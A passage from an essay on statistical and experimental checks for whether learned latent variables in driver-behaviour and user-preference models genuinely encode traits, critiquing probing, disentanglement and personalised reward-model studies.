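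On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%. For the MIG, the seed's share ranged from 12% on one dataset to 71% on another. A single trained model is therefore poor evidence of how well a method works. Reporting the best of several runs is worse, because the best of 50 normally distributed scores is on average more than two standard deviations above the mean.

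Another of their tests is relevant to studies that tune a model in a simulator, where labels exist, and then apply the same settings to real drivers. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. The figure fell to 59.3% when the dataset changed, and to 54.9%, barely better than picking at random, when both the dataset and the measure changed.

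They also found that the methods encourage the axes to be independent in random draws of z, while the measures usually use the posterior means. For most methods, stronger regularisation made the axes less correlated in the draws but more correlated in the means. Anyone relying on a heavy KL weight to keep two traits apart should therefore check the correlations between the means.

All these datasets consisted of images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors and no confounds. Drivers' traits and circumstances are unlikely to be so few, independent or free of confounds.

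### Random labels and new people

A probe with many parameters can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with the 2018 language model ELMo. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo's internal vectors. For comparison, they made a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, the same wherever the word occurs. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

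A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but much more of the network's score could come from memorisation. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

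For drivers, the equivalent control gives each person a random label and attaches it to all of that person's recordings. A probe that predicts these labels on further recordings of the same people has learned to recognise individuals. Testing on new people removes this problem, because the probe can't predict a random label for someone it wasn't trained on. If a study has 40 drivers with 25 recordings each, a random split of the 1,000 recordings puts nearly every driver in both halves. The researcher should split by driver instead. The sample size for judging a lasting trait is 40, not 1,000. Memorisation can't explain the 98.08% that Liu and colleagues' classifier scored at the T-junction, because a linear classifier on a two-dimensional z has only three parameters.

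*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested otherwise. A high control score may partly reflect how well the vectors preserve each word's identity. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of how much information z contains about a trait.

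### Untrained encoders

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because probes and other methods often find plausible results in networks with random weights.

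The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B copies of the network with fresh random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level. The test would take minutes for a small driving encoder.

The paper tried this on BERT, a language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than chance. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies, although the later layers tended to do better. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper also used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors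 of another language model. The raw word vectors already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered it to about 0.38, and the trained layers did better than the randomised ones.

BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results, because even random layers pass on much of what is in the words. But the sentiment probes' success isn't good evidence that training put that information there.

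When z has very few dimensions, an encoder with random weights may be too weak a baseline. A random encoder that compresses a whole trajectory into two numbers loses most of the information in it, so a trained encoder could score higher just by keeping the average speed and gap. PCA with the same number of dimensions is a stronger baseline.

### 160 tests

The multiple-testing problem in the salmon study also applies to latent axes. A researcher who correlates 32 axes with five traits runs 160 tests. At the 5% level, an average of eight will be significant even if z is pure noise.

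The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, 160, giving about 0.0003. With 200 people, this raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.14 to 0.25. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/160, and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted results are false on average.

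The number of tests has to include every axis, trait, layer and training run the researcher tried. If the researcher trains ten models and reports the best one, the 160 tests become 1,600.

### Personality in 128 numbers

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) uses several of these tools to study real people. It gives each person a z of 128 numbers, learned from that person's posts without personality labels. A small network converts z into 24 vectors and places them in front of the prompt of a language model with fixed weights. Training adjusts z so that the model assigns a high probability to the person's posts, and a higher one than it would with somebody else's z. The second condition discourages the network from ignoring z. For new people, an encoder predicts z from their posts, and 60 optimisation steps then refine it.

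The labels come from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a personality test with four axes. Forum users had displayed their own types beside their names. Cho and Cheong trained a linear probe for each axis on the latents of 120 people who were not in the model's training data. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on 96 people and testing on the other 24 in each fold.

| MBTI axis | Probe AUC |
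|---|---|
| Thinking or feeling | 0.741 |
| Extraversion or introversion | 0.687 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.647 |
| Sensing or intuition | 0.644 |

Cho and Cheong say all four results are well above chance, but they give no confidence intervals or random-label control for the probes. With 120 people split equally between two types, an AUC of 0.644 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.74. The groups in this corpus are unequal, which makes the interval wider.

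Cho and Cheong then looked at the ten leading principal components, the directions along which people's latents vary most. None of the 40 correlations between these components and the four axes was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They conclude that labels can be used to find a direction for each trait, but that the traits are not among the largest differences between people in z. A researcher who inspects only the main axes of a latent can therefore miss a trait that is readable from z.

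The strongest of the 40 correlations, 0.393 between the second component and thinking or feeling, doesn't fit that conclusion. With 120 people, its p-value would be about 0.00001, far below the 0.00125 threshold for the smallest of 40 p-values. It would miss that threshold only if the test used about 64 people or fewer, and Cho and Cheong give no separate sample size for the test. If the two types are about equally common and the component is roughly normal, a correlation of 0.393 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, so this single component would be nearly as good as the probe on all 128 numbers. The evidence that the trait is not on a main axis is therefore doubtful for thinking or feeling, but more convincing for the other three traits.

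The study also reports that the four probe directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105, and infers that the model stores the traits largely independently. But four probes that had learned only noise would look just as perpendicular, since random directions in 128 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.07.

The test of whether the language model uses z is stronger. Given each person's z, the model answered 12 interview questions, and classifiers trained on real people's posts predicted the person's MBTI type from the answers. The AUC was 0.782 with the person's own z, 0.468 with another person's and 0.556 with none. These classifiers used the same writing-style encoder that supplied the input for z. With two unrelated text encoders, the AUC was 0.686 and 0.790, so copied style doesn't explain the whole result. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that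 topic might explain some of it.

Results were much weaker for the Big Five traits, which have better support in psychology. No method exceeded an AUC of 0.601 on one group of 120 people or a correlation of 0.208 on another.

### "Dimension 33"

David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, starts from the latent and looks for a trait to match it. The data are survey answers from 2,058 people, about 1,144 short texts each. David condensed each person's answers into 384 numbers and trained a VAE with 64 latent axes on them. Dimension 33 stood out because it had the most variance and the widest range. People at its high end gave 62.9 more extreme answers, such as "Strongly Agree", and 73.3 fewer "Neither" answers than people at its low end. Both differences had p < 0.001, and the effect size was over 0.8 standard deviations. David interprets the dimension as opinion strength and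 decisiveness.

The test is circular because the encoder apparently computed z from the same answers that David then compared. If an axis retains any information about people's answers, those at its two ends will differ in some of them. The hypothesis of no difference was therefore false before the test began, and with 2,058 people a tiny p-value was almost guaranteed. Choosing the dimension by its variance was not circular, because that choice didn't depend on which answers differed. However, the axis's name seems to have come from looking at which answers differed, and the paper mentions neither people held back for a fresh test nor a correction for the number of comparisons.

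Comparing the extremes also makes a weak relation look strong. Suppose the number of "Neither" answers has a correlation of only 0.25 with an axis, so the axis leaves 94% of the variance in that number unexplained. If David's extremes were the top and bottom tenths of the axis, the average number of "Neither" answers in the two groups would still differ by about 0.9 standard deviations. A correlation over everyone would be much easier to interpret.

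Even a real difference might not reflect decisiveness, because some people favour the ends of any scale they are given, which survey researchers treat as a response style. To distinguish this response style from decisiveness, David could choose and name the dimension using half the people, then test it in the other half against something the encoder hadn't received, such as how long they take to reach a decision. The dataset also contains about 197 later "update" texts per person, which would allow a simpler test if they weren't used to compute z.

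David acknowledges that the latent space is identifiable only up to rotation and rescaling, and that Dimension 33 is therefore not unique. Repeating the analysis with several seeds would show whether a direction for extreme answers appears each time, even if its number changes.

### A correlation that speed explains entirely

A latent can pass all of these controls and still track something other than the intended trait. Suppose z1 correlates at 0.56 with aggressiveness across 200 drivers. This correlation is highly significant, even after correction for 160 tests, and it holds for new drivers and every seed. But z1 also correlates at 0.80 with average speed, which correlates at 0.70 with aggressiveness.

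The partial correlation measures what remains between z1 and aggressiveness (a) after removing from each the part that speed (s) predicts:

r(z1, a given s) = [r(z1, a) − r(z1, s) × r(a, s)] / √[(1 − r(z1, s)²)(1 − r(a, s)²)]

= (0.56 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.

So z1 is a speed axis, and it correlates with aggressiveness only because the aggressive drivers in this dataset go faster. Among drivers with the same average speed, z1 does not identify the aggressive ones.

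Testing with random labels wouldn't reveal this confound. A probe could read speed from z1, predict the real labels fairly well and fail completely on random ones, which would give it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong when a confound could produce the same score.

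*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control for such cases. Its probes predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A driving researcher could group drivers into narrow speed bands and shuffle the aggressiveness labels within each band. Unlike the partial correlation, this also works when the relationships are curved.

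Both methods need an accurate measurement of the confound. Suppose the recordings are short, so measured speed correlates only 0.9 with a driver's usual speed. The correlations with measured speed fall from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.70 to 0.63. The partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.20, which is statistically significant with 200 drivers, even though z1 still encodes only speed.

A latent can track a trait even if their partial correlation, controlling for speed, is zero. If aggressiveness makes people drive faster, speed is one of the ways the trait shows, and controlling for it removes real evidence of the trait. The researcher should control for speed if it varied for an unrelated reason, such as some drivers happening to get emptier roads. The three correlations among the latent, the trait and speed could be identical in both cases, so the researcher can't use them to tell which case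 applies.

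## Changing the trait or the latent and watching what follows

An experiment can separate these two cases. In a simulator, the researcher can make a driver more aggressive while keeping the road and traffic the same. If the driver then goes faster and z1 rises, speed is one of the ways the trait shows. If speed and z1 both stay the same, the original correlation came from something else, such as emptier roads.

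Correlation also does not show whether the model uses z1, because an encoder can record a trait that has no effect on the decoder's output. To test this, the researcher has to change the latent instead of the trait.

### Three experiments

To test whether the trait moves the latent, a researcher can:

1. Choose a scene, meaning the road, the starting positions, the other drivers and the random seed.
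2. Run it twice, with one driver's aggressiveness at 0.2 and then at 0.8.
3. Encode both drives and record how far the posterior mean moves on each axis.
4. Repeat this over several hundred scenes.
5. Do the same for other variables, such as traffic density, without changing the driver.

Step 5 matters because an axis can respond to more than the trait. In the earlier example, z1 = a + r, where a is aggressiveness and r is road openness. Raising either one by 0.6 raises z1 by 0.6, so a rise in z1 when aggressiveness increases doesn't show that the axis tracks aggressiveness alone. The researcher should also compare each shift with the posterior's spread.

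Fixing the seed may not be enough to keep the traffic the same. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, one extra draw by the aggressive driver changes the numbers every other car gets from then on. Giving each car its own sequence prevents this.

The T-junction simulator changes desired speed and gap together. To test what separates the two clusters, a researcher could change the gap alone, then the speed alone, and see which one moves a driver from one cluster to the other.

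To test whether the decoder's output changes with the latent, the researcher can swap the latents of two people. Suppose driver A keeps a gap of 0.6 metres and driver B keeps 0.4. The researcher runs the decoder in A's scene with B's z. In a simulator, the researcher can also put the real driver B into A's scene and measure the gap B keeps there. If that gap is 0.4 metres and the decoder's gap falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the swap produced three quarters of the true difference. Swapping only z1 tests that axis by itself.

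This experiment needs a control in which the decoder gets a z from another recording of A. If that changes the gap as much as B's z does, z encodes something about the recording rather than a lasting trait of the driver. Exchanging latents also has an advantage over setting them by hand, as Morton and Kochenderfer did, because each z comes from a real recording.

Finally, the researcher can shuffle the latents, so that each driver gets another driver's, and measure how much prediction accuracy or task success drops. Shuffling is usually better than setting z to zero, because zero may lie between clusters of encoded drivers, where the model may do badly just because it wasn't trained on such values.

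Training a new model without z tests whether the task requires z, not whether the original model relies on it. Suppose a self-driving policy succeeds 90% of the time with the correct latents and 70% with shuffled ones, while a new policy trained without z succeeds 88% of the time. The original policy relies heavily on z, but the task hardly requires it, because the new policy can get nearly the same information elsewhere. Shuffling latents only among drivers with similar speeds would show whether the original policy uses anything in z besides speed.

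### Inferring a user from a few choices

Researchers have applied versions of these experiments to Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues for predicting which of two chatbot responses a user will prefer. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector. The encoder infers z from several of the user's choices, and the reward model gives a new response a score r that depends on z. The probability that the user prefers response A to response B is

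p = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, z) − r(A, z))).

A response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The standard approach uses the same formula without z, so it gives every user the same scores and can't satisfy two users who disagree.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In the Pets dataset, each response describes one of four animals, and two types of user agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about the middle two. UltraFeedback-P is a harder dataset with varied prompts and responses. The responses already have scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and each simulated user chooses the response that scores higher on one quality. One version has two types of user and another has four.

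With the language model GPT-2, VPL predicted 100% of the disputed choices in Pets, compared with 63.27% for a single shared reward. On UltraFeedback-P, it scored 74.75% against 49.84% with two types of user, and 61.49% against 53.48% with four. A t-SNE plot showed the two types in separate clusters.

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained VPL with two newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two types of Pets user formed separate clusters. On UltraFeedback-P, users of all types merged into one cluster.

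The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their versions of UltraFeedback-P apparently differed. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types disagree about every pair, a shared reward can't score above 50%, and their shared reward scored 49.84%. The shared reward in Kim and Kim's study scored 62.25%, which is possible only if the types agree on at least about a quarter of the pairs, so each choice in their data revealed less about the user.

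### Creating an opposite user

Kim and Kim's main test changes the input to the encoder. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in every one of a user's choices. This creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences who has seen the same text. They encode both users and compare the posteriors.

On Pets with the 3B model, the posterior mean changed sign, from μ for a user to about −μ for that user's opposite, while the spread stayed the same. The difference between the two means was small early in training and grew as the model learned. With the 8B model, the encoder produced the same mean and spread for a user and that user's opposite. Kim and Kim attribute collapse partly to the decoder, which receives the full prompt and response and can learn to predict choices fairly well without z. They also attribute it to the difficulty of compressing noisy choices between complicated texts.

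If the mean of z shifts when the user's choices change, the encoder is responding to those choices, but the decoder may still ignore z. Kim and Kim tested the decoder by replacing z with random noise from the prior. In collapsed VPL runs, this barely changed the probability the model assigned to the user's real choices.

A perfect sign flip doesn't show which trait z encodes. Suppose a user who values helpfulness usually picks the longer response, because longer responses in the dataset tend to be more helpful. Inverting her choices produces a user who usually picks the shorter, less helpful response. If z encoded only her preference for length, its sign would flip just as perfectly. To tell whether z encodes helpfulness or length, the researcher would need choices between responses of equal length, or between long unhelpful responses and short helpful ones.

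The opposite users can also be unlike anyone in the training data. In Kim and Kim's version of Pets, both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, so their opposites like rabbits best and birds least. The flip may therefore partly reflect how the encoder handles unfamiliar input.

Kim and Kim also counted "active" dimensions, those on which the posterior mean varies noticeably between users. With four types of user, none of VPL's 1,024 dimensions was active at any of three KL weights, for either language model. With two types, about 90% were active at the middle weight, so the latent had not collapsed. But this variation between users didn't help VPL predict their choices. Its accuracy was about the same as a shared reward's, at 62.37% against 62.25% for the 3B model and 62.66% against 62.59% for the 8B model.

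### A remedy that builds in the flip

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has three parts. The first is an extra term in the loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + 0.1 × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite user. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The term is therefore smallest when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction.

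The second part reshapes the bell-curve posterior so that it can represent more complicated patterns of preference. The encoder outputs an additional vector for the user and another for the opposite user. SPL shifts z using half the difference between these vectors, which changes sign when the choices are inverted, and stretches z using half their sum, which doesn't change. In the third part, z rescales and shifts the vector that represents a response, so the influence of z on the score can vary from user to user.

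The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Data | Language model | Shared reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.48 | 99.67 | 100.0 |
| Pets | 8B | 60.74 | 75.33 | 100.0 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 3B | 62.25 | 62.37 | 63.28 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 8B | 62.59 | 62.66 | 63.71 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 3B | 57.07 | 57.03 | 61.56 |
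| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 8B | 57.40 | 57.14 | 62.21 |

SPL beats VPL by about 5 points with four types of user but by only about 1 point with two. To imitate careless users, Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the choices at random in the four-type data, and SPL's accuracy with the 3B model fell only from 61.56% to 61.41%. Accuracy depended more on how many choices the encoder received. With two to four pairs per user, SPL scored 58.12%, about 1 point above a shared reward.

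In the table, VPL did 15 points better than a shared reward on Pets with the 8B model. This is puzzling because the swap test found that VPL had collapsed there, and a fully collapsed latent should do about as well as a shared reward. The paper gives two different KL weights for Pets, so the swap test and the accuracy figures may come from different runs.

On the four-type data, removing the extra loss term lowered the 3B model's accuracy by about 3 points but the 8B model's by only 0.13. The reshaping step also uses the opposite user, which may explain why removing the term barely affected the 8B model.

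Because SPL's training rewards a sign flip, the swap test is no longer independent evidence that its latent represents preferences. The training term uses a cosine, which ignores vector length, so even tiny means of opposite sign would satisfy it. SPL's accuracy on held-out choices is much better evidence.

These users were all simulated. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested VPL on real people's choices from two collections of chatbot conversations, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. VPL predicted 55% to 57% of the choices from Chatbot Arena, with a margin of error of almost 6 points, and 58% of those from PRISM. Reward models without personalisation, using the same language models, predicted 68% to 69% on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM. But they had more training data, because they could learn from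 people who had made too few choices for VPL, so the comparison doesn't show that z was useless. Shuffling z between users would have tested more directly whether it helped.

### Directions inside language models

Large language models also have internal activations, long vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Nobody trains these to represent personality, but some directions in them correspond to traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, describes a method called persona vectors for finding such directions. It starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as warmth, and collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

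v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

To steer the model, the researcher adds αv to its activations as it generates text. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, which could help when further training has given the model an unwanted trait. The researcher can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the same vector. Steering works only if the model uses the direction, whereas monitoring requires only that the trait be readable from the activations.

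A difference between averages includes everything that differs between the two groups. If the warm responses average 200 words and the others 100, v will probably include a direction for length, and steering towards warmth will also lengthen responses. Matching the groups for length would remove this side effect. The researcher should also measure factual accuracy, willingness to disagree and other qualities before and after steering, because any of them could change along with warmth.

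One extension described in the book applies the method to the Big Five personality traits and extracts a vector for each end of each trait. Comparing the two vectors is a simple test of whether the trait lies on a single axis. If extraversion does, its vector should point in almost exactly the opposite direction to the vector for introversion. Otherwise, reducing extraversion won't simply produce introversion.

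Persona vectors describe the model's manner, whereas z in VPL describes a person. The two are easy to confuse in conversation. A model that detects anger in a user's message might reply calmly, so "the user is angry" and "the reply is angry" need separate directions. If angry messages in the dataset mostly receive angry replies, a difference between averages will mix the two. A researcher can separate them by collecting examples of all four combinations of calm or angry users and calm or angry replies.

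Steering can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a researcher pushes activations along a "user is a beginner" direction and the model's explanations become simpler. The model may now represent the user as a beginner, or the push may only have simplified its style. To help distinguish these, the researcher could ask the model to reply with only the title of the textbook that best suits the user. A change in style would have little effect on such a short answer, but a change in how the model represents the user should change which book it names.

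### When an intervention misleads

A large shift along v can put a model into states it never reaches by itself, as when ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the shift is 8. The model may then produce very warm text or nonsense, but either would be weak evidence about what causes ordinary differences in warmth. The researcher should report results for several sizes of shift. An effect that appears at 1 or 2 standard deviations and grows steadily is much more convincing than one that appears suddenly at 8.

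Even a modest push can change behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the trait. Suppose a driving model's internal state has two numbers, u and w. The first, u, equals the driver's aggressiveness, but the decoder ignores it. The decoder sets the car's speed from w, but w is 0 for every real driver. The researcher studies the direction

(u + w)/√2.

This direction correlates perfectly with aggressiveness in the data because w never varies. The researcher then moves a calm driver's state from (−1, 0) along this direction until its projection matches that of an aggressive driver at (1, 0). The new state is (0, 1), and the car speeds up because w has risen from 0 to 1.

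The direction has passed a correlation test and a steering test, although the driver's aggressiveness never affects speed in this model in ordinary use. Exchanging the whole state would have exposed the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) does not change speed. Moving u and w separately would have exposed it too.

However, a direction can include an ignored number like u without being misleading. If w also rose with aggressiveness in real drivers, steering along the same direction would work through the model's normal pathway, even though changing u had no effect. The researcher has to check whether the part of the direction that affects behaviour varies with the trait in ordinary data.

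### Useful latents need not be interpretable

An intervention can also show that a latent improves performance on a task, but this is weak evidence that its individual axes track traits. A policy can undo a rotation of the latent space in its first layer of weights, so it could succeed just as often with axes that each mix several traits.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) train VPL across separate devices, called clients, which keep their users' choices private. Half the clients have only choices about helpfulness, and the other half have only choices about harmlessness. In a t-SNE plot, the latents of the two groups remain mixed throughout training, which Koo and colleagues describe as posterior collapse.

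The method still did better than alternatives without a latent. In the test with ten clients and the language model Qwen-2, GPT-4o judged the method's responses more helpful than a fixed model's 62% of the time, compared with 49% for FedBiscuit, which uses one preference model for everyone. For harmlessness, the figures were 85% and 75%. A collapsed latent couldn't have personalised anything, so either z contained information that the plot didn't show or the gain came from another part of the training. Koo and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by shuffling z between clients.

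There are reasons to doubt that z represented preferences. On clients outside the training data, the method's lead over FedBiscuit in helpfulness shrank to under 2 points, and it did 3 points worse on harmlessness. Also, for a given z, the published equation for the preference model adds one fixed amount to the first response's score and another to the second's, whatever the responses say. This can express a preference for the first position, but not for helpful responses.

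Koo and colleagues' improved version did much better on new clients, winning 63% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness. The two clear clusters in its plot are partly a result of training, because the loss pulls each client's z towards one of two prototypes.

Research on simulated people also suggests that the most realistic model may not be the most useful one for training a robot. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, compared eight models of motorway drivers and six models of people handing over an object. They scored each model on how closely its behaviour resembled human data, trained a robot policy with it, and tested that policy with all the models for the same task. No measure of realism consistently identified the best training partner.

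In traffic of Intelligent Driver Model cars, for example, a policy trained in the same kind of traffic earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with five of the other driver models earned more, even though three of those models were neural networks whose simulated cars had crash rates of 45% to 63%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training among difficult cars may have taught the policy to cope with more situations, but training among cars that moved almost at random worked poorly.

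The study tested whole models of behaviour rather than the meaning of latent axes, so it supports the point about interpretability only indirectly. Jiang and colleagues did, however, use autoencoders to compress the trajectories into a learned latent space before measuring how far simulated behaviour was from human behaviour. On the motorway, choosing a training partner by one of these measures gave the best one when the autoencoder had 64 units in its hidden layers. With 256 units and the same number of latent dimensions, it gave a partner that was 61% of the way from the best to the worst. A researcher who judges realism in a learned latent space should therefore repeat the measurement with several encoders.

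A readable representation may not be useful either. Ryan and colleagues' own method produces a written persona of each user, rather than a vector, and selects some of that user's past choices. A language model then uses these to predict new choices. With the largest model they tested, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.69% with neither, 53.70% with personas alone, and 61.97% with past choices, whether or not personas were included. The personas seem to have added nothing for this model, though the margin of error was about 4 points. For an 8B model, personas alone raised accuracy from 53.70% to 57.39%.

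Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas' accuracy against short statements that PRISM users had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a statement. Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56.1% matched the right user's statement, but 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's. Many were evidently general enough to fit almost anyone.

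## Evidence from people: judges of the axis and real behaviour

A persona that fits almost anyone can still seem accurate to its reader, and so can the name of a latent axis. If a researcher watches a few generated drives and calls z1 "aggressiveness", nothing in the experiment could have contradicted that judgement. Other people can test the name by trying to use the axis, or by naming it themselves before they hear the researcher's name for it. People can also be the subjects of the study. Researchers cannot set a real driver's temperament as they can in a simulator, so they need other evidence of the trait to compare with z.

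### Rebuilding a target with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a scored task to test how well people can use latent axes. Participants see two pictures decoded from different values of z and try to make one match the other by moving sliders, one for each latent axis. The picture changes immediately, and the screen shows the percentage of agreement with the target. Participants who haven't matched it after 30 seconds (45 on one dataset) may move on. Those who understand what each slider does should succeed more often.

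To find out whether the task really measures understanding, Ross and colleagues needed models that they already knew to be clear or confusing. For two artificial datasets they could build a clear one, a decoder that takes the true factors as its input. The first dataset was dSprites, where the factors are an object's shape, size, rotation and position. The second consisted of curves that combine a straight line with a wave. A plain autoencoder, with very low disentanglement scores, was the confusing one. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried all the models, and they matched these shares of the targets:

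| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |

They then used the task on images of handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. With five latent dimensions, people matched 38% of the targets using a plain autoencoder, 40% using a VAE, and 62% using a variant that pushes the axes toward statistical independence. The best model, at 73%, was trained with labels so that the digit's identity had its own control.

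The digit scores probably understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. With ten dimensions, they kept 42% of the people who tried the plain autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the labelled model. The reported scores were 35% and 71%. Counting everyone they excluded as having matched nothing would lower the scores to about 15% and 62%.

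For comparison, they built a second task that resembles judging a printed traversal. Participants saw one example and guessed whether a hidden latent was low, medium or high, using traversals or sets of other examples. This task did not reliably separate the models. On the curves, people who used sets of examples were right 81% of the time with the confusing autoencoder and 65% with the true factors, because they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the axis did. Some true factors were also impossible to judge this way, since a shape turned by almost a full circle looks like one that hasn't turned. The traversal's left-to-right layout also made horizontal position hard to judge, while people judged vertical position almost perfectly.

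People can sometimes match a target without understanding the axes. With the plain autoencoder, several participants nudged one slider after another and watched the match percentage. Lucky matches are also more likely when a model can only produce a narrow range of pictures. Ross and colleagues doubt that luck explains their results. Their labelled digit model reproduced images more accurately than the variant with independent axes, which suggests it has a wider range, and people still did better with it.

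One participant noticed that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, and found this confusing. The latent space was rotated, which was easy to see because people already think of position as horizontal and vertical. They have no equally firm idea of the natural axes of driving temperament, so a rotated axis could go unnoticed there. Success with the sliders is therefore evidence that people can learn what an axis does, but not that it matches the trait behind the data.

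The names people choose for a slider also show whether they agree on what it does. In a smaller study, participants could type a label beside each slider while thinking aloud. Those who named the labelled model's digit control agreed on what it did. For another of its sliders they wrote "thickness", "wide", "width" and "horiz thickness somewhat", which is close to agreement. For a third they wrote "up", "widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". If a researcher had named that slider alone, readers would have seen only one of these names and not learned that other people saw something different.

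### Finding the odd one out

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, had earlier devised a simpler test for topic models, which represent each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Researchers usually present a topic by printing its most probable words and leaving the reader to see the theme. Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked eight people to find it. The intruder is obvious if the five words have a clear theme; otherwise people can only guess, and they will be right one time in six.

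One topic from newspaper articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic. An author would probably have called this topic "politics" without checking further.

In a second task, people read the start of a document and picked which of four topics didn't belong. The model had given three of the topics a high weight in that document and the fourth a low weight.

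Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. They also calculated the usual statistical measure, the probability each model assigns to the words of documents it hasn't seen. The correlated topic model generally did best on this measure and worst with the human judges.

The statistical differences were small. Even on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where the correlated model had a clear lead, it gave each word only about 4% more probability than the next-best model. The intruder test may also put the correlated model at a disadvantage, since Chang and colleagues suggest that the intruder could come from a closely related topic and so be harder to spot. Still, a better fit evidently doesn't guarantee latents that make more sense to people, so a driving model's low reconstruction error is not evidence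 that its axis is named correctly.

Both tests could be adapted to driving. For the intruder test, a researcher could take five clips of cars from the top tenth of z1 and one from the bottom tenth, shuffle them, and ask eight judges to pick the odd one out. If the judges were guessing, four or more would be right only about 3% of the time. Success would show that the five clips share something visible. That shared feature could be speed, so all six cars should have the same average speed. A second group of judges could then describe the axis in their own words. A third could choose between the researcher's name for the axis and alternatives such as "in a hurry", "inexperienced" and "on an empty road".

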